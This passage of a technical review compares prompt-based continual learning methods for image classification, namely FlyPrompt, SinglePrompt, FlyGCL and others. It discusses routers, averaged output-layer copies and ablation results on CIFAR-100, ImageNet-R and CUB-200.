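where W is the current output layer and α is 0.9 for one copy and 0.99 for the other. If a weight drops from 1.0 to 0.5 and stays there, after ten updates the first copy has it at 0.67 and the second at 0.95. When the next prompt set starts training, the old set's copies stop changing and preserve the output layer roughly as it was at that point.

At test time the router picks a set, and the model classifies the image three times, once with the current output layer and once with each of the set's two old copies. It converts each result to probabilities and takes the highest value for each class. Suppose the current layer gives a horse picture 0.55 for truck and 0.35 for horse, and the copies give horse 0.70 and 0.60, with truck below 0.30 in both. The combined scores are 0.70 for horse and 0.55 for truck, so the model correctly predicts horse, whereas the current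 layer alone would have predicted truck.

One copy provides most of the benefit. On CIFAR-100, FlyPrompt with its router but no copies finished at 84.23%. Adding only the faster copy gave 86.36%, adding only the slower one gave 86.41%, and adding both gave 86.76%. A still slower copy, with α = 0.999, gave 84.39%. An average task in this set-up has about 470 updates. After that many, about 63% of such a copy still comes from the output layer as it was before the task began.

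### How much the router adds

Yan and colleagues switched the two parts on and off while keeping separate prompts for each task. The table gives final accuracy. The last column uses the backbone that was trained further on ImageNet-1k.

| Version of FlyPrompt | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R | CIFAR-100, second backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompts only | 83.65% | 52.58% | 67.62% |
| With router | 84.23% | 52.76% | 69.73% |
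| With averaged output layers | 83.75% | 53.65% | 68.66% |
| With both | 86.76% | 55.27% | 80.39% |

With the standard backbone, the router alone adds 0.6 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.2 on ImageNet-R, both well within the variation between runs. The averaged output layers alone add 0.1 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.1 on ImageNet-R. Together, the two add 3.1 and 2.7 points, respectively. With the second backbone, they add nearly 13 points on CIFAR-100.

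This is probably because the router's choice matters more when each prompt set has its own copies of the output layer. Without these copies, a horse picture may get the right prompt but still go through an output layer that has since adapted to trucks. Choosing the right set now also selects an output layer from when the model was learning horses, but the old copies help little if the router picks the wrong set.

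The router helped some other methods much more. S-Prompt++, in the next table, also trains separate prompts for each task and chooses among them with a learned linear rule. Each cell gives final accuracy for the original method, then with FlyPrompt's router, then with both the router and the averaged output layers.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DualPrompt | 76.62 / 83.65 / 86.14 | 40.80 / 51.11 / 54.00 | 62.43 / 63.81 / 72.75 |
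| MISA | 80.75 / 83.82 / 86.66 | 45.08 / 54.02 / 56.62 | 60.20 / 65.55 / 74.68 |
| S-Prompt++ | 83.48 / 83.93 / 86.67 | 49.13 / 52.30 / 55.24 | 64.73 / 64.72 / 73.42 |
| MVP | 63.22 / 62.33 / 64.52 | 32.63 / 31.59 / 35.45 | 50.07 / 48.25 / 51.84 |

The router alone raises DualPrompt's accuracy by 7 points on CIFAR-100 and 10 on ImageNet-R, so its keys were lowering accuracy substantially. S-Prompt++ gains less than half a point on CIFAR-100, and MVP loses accuracy on all three datasets. With the router, the first three methods all reach just under 84% on CIFAR-100, about the same as FlyPrompt without it. On CUB-200, the output layers matter more than the choice of prompt. The router adds only 1.4 points to DualPrompt, and the output layers then add another 9.

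With both parts, MISA even outperforms FlyPrompt on ImageNet-R and CUB-200. FlyPrompt's own prompts are evidently not the source of its advantage.

### Can both papers be right?

The papers' CIFAR-100 results agree more than their conclusions do. With a linear output layer, Park and colleagues get about 82% accuracy whether the model chooses prompts by key, at random or not at all. Yan and colleagues get about 84% from FlyPrompt without averaged output layers, with or without its router. Both groups reach about 87% by correcting the output layer. Park and colleagues remove the advantage of classes with long weight vectors, and Yan and colleagues bring back older weights.

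How much a wrong choice costs depends on how different the prompts are. Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-inspired hierarchical modularity for general continual learning*, express this as a bound on the loss from imperfect coordination:

loss ≤ (rate of wrong choices) × (cost of a wrong choice) + (error from combining predictions).

If the model picks the wrong prompt for 40% of images, and 3% of those images are misclassified as a result, accuracy falls by 1.2 points. If the prompts are interchangeable, even choosing at random doesn't reduce accuracy. The paper argues that a good pretrained backbone makes a wrong choice less harmful because the backbone already maps similar images to similar features.

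DualPrompt may gain so much from the router because it trains its expert prompts by task number but chooses them by key, and the key can easily select a prompt trained for a different task. In the pool that Park and colleagues describe, prompts are selected by nearest key in both training and use, so an image tends to get a prompt that has trained on similar images. FlyPrompt starts each new set of prompts from the average of the earlier ones, which may keep the sets similar enough for a wrong choice to do little harm.

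With five separate prompt sets, each set also trains on only a fifth of the stream on average, while a single prompt trains on all of it. Sun and colleagues found that L2P and DualPrompt lose accuracy on ImageNet-R when they move from ordinary offline training to Si-Blurry. Most of this loss comes from having only one pass over the data, because these methods rely on refining their prompts repeatedly. Any benefit from specialisation has to make up for this shorter training.

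Specialisation does improve accuracy in an artificial test in *Brain-inspired hierarchical modularity*. The model imitates the smell system of a fruit fly and learns 100 artificial odours, which the experimenters divide into five groups of similar classes. Each of five small classifiers was accurate on its own group and poor on the others, so a wrong choice lowers accuracy. Choosing among them gave an average final accuracy of 29.1%, compared with 19.2% for one shared classifier.

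Two results are still hard to reconcile. FlyPrompt reached 73.22% on CIFAR-100 without separate prompts for each task and without averaged output layers. If that version kept one shared prompt, having several sets adds more than 10 points in Yan and colleagues' runs and nothing in Park and colleagues'. If it had no prompt, the results don't conflict, because the 10 points would be the benefit of using prompts at all.

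Separate output layers have a clear advantage when training omits the batch mask. Without the mask, FlyPrompt's accuracy on CIFAR-100 falls only from 86.76% to 83.62%, whereas SinglePrompt's falls by almost 36 points. Old copies of the output layer preserve the scores that unmasked training later lowers, and the router selects the right copies. A good choice of prompt set can therefore provide much of the mask's benefit, but it adds little when the mask is already in use.

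### Why the two scores are not a fair contest

SinglePrompt's lead of 0.8 points on CIFAR-100 and 3.6 on ImageNet-R could come from the set-ups, which differ in several ways.

| | SinglePrompt | FlyPrompt |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 32 | 64 |
| Updates per batch | not stated | 3 |
| Sets of prompts | 1 | 5 |
| Prompt vectors per layer in each set | 40 | 20 |
| Output layer | cosine | linear, with averaged copies |
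| Passes through the backbone per test image | 1 | 2 |

FlyPrompt's parameter count implies 20 vectors, but the description of the experiments gives 5. The batch size changes which classes the mask protects. The papers may also use different pretrained weights.

SinglePrompt's main table leaves out FlyPrompt, which appeared two months earlier. Neither paper combines a router with cosine scores or gives a single prompt averaged copies of a cosine output layer. A fair test would compare one prompt with five routed sets on the same streams, trying each with a linear, a cosine and an averaged output layer.

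### The highest scores without stored images

FlyGCL, the method in *Brain-inspired hierarchical modularity*, is the successor to FlyPrompt. It keeps the router and the averaged output layers, but its separate modules can be prompts, LoRA matrices or adapters. For image classification it also adds a second classifier, which applies RanPAC's kind of regression to the frozen features. The final score of class c is

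log p_c + λ_t a_c, with λ_t = λ_max (t/T)²,

where p_c is the probability from the averaged output layers, a_c the score from the regression and t/T the fraction of the stream that has passed.

Suppose the output layers give a horse picture 0.5 for truck and 0.4 for horse, while the regression scores are 0.1 for truck and 0.9 for horse. With λ_max = 1, the regression has a weight of 0.04 a fifth of the way through the stream, and truck still wins. At the end the weight is 1, and horse wins with a combined score of −0.02 against −0.59 for truck. This schedule suits a classifier that is weak early on and strong at the end, as RanPAC was. However, it requires the length of the stream in advance, which a system in continuous use would not know.

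The table compares final accuracy with the standard backbone and no stored images.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | ImageNet-R | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SinglePrompt | 87.53% | 82.87% | 58.88% | – |
| FlyPrompt | 86.76% | – | 55.27% | 73.40% |
| MISA with FlyPrompt's two parts | 86.66% | – | 56.62% | 74.68% |
| FlyGCL with prompts | 87.59% | – | 59.62% | 84.93% |
| FlyGCL with adapters | 87.29% | – | 62.64% | 84.37% |
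| FlyGCL with LoRA | 87.64% | – | 63.74% | 84.79% |

All six results on CIFAR-100 are within a point of one another, so the dataset no longer separates these methods. FlyGCL improves on the other two datasets, most of all on CUB-200, where its prompt version scores 11.5 points higher than FlyPrompt. The added classifier is the most likely cause, because frozen features already distinguished many birds that earlier prompt methods confused, and FlyGCL now uses those features directly for classification.

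FlyGCL's published ablation does not isolate its new classifier. With prompts on CIFAR-100, FlyGCL reaches 83.83% with the router alone, 83.72% with averaged output layers alone, and 87.59% with both. The two partial versions score about the same as FlyPrompt's partial versions, which suggests that most of the improvement over FlyPrompt comes from the new classifier. A version with neither part reaches 65.95%, far below the 83.65% that FlyPrompt reached with separate prompts only, so the two ablations must start from different baselines.

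LoRA beats prompts by 4 points on ImageNet-R, although a single shared LoRA did worse than a prompt in Park and colleagues' CIFAR-100 runs. FlyGCL achieves the highest ImageNet-R result, 70.97%, using adapters on the backbone that was further trained on ImageNet-1k. That training included photographs of the same categories, so the score partly reflects what the backbone learned before continual learning began.

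Yan and colleagues compare FlyGCL with L2P, DualPrompt, CODA-Prompt, MVP and MISA, but not with SinglePrompt. FlyGCL's prompt version scores only 0.06 points higher than SinglePrompt on CIFAR-100 and 0.74 points higher on ImageNet-R, even though it has a router, five sets of prompts and a second classifier.
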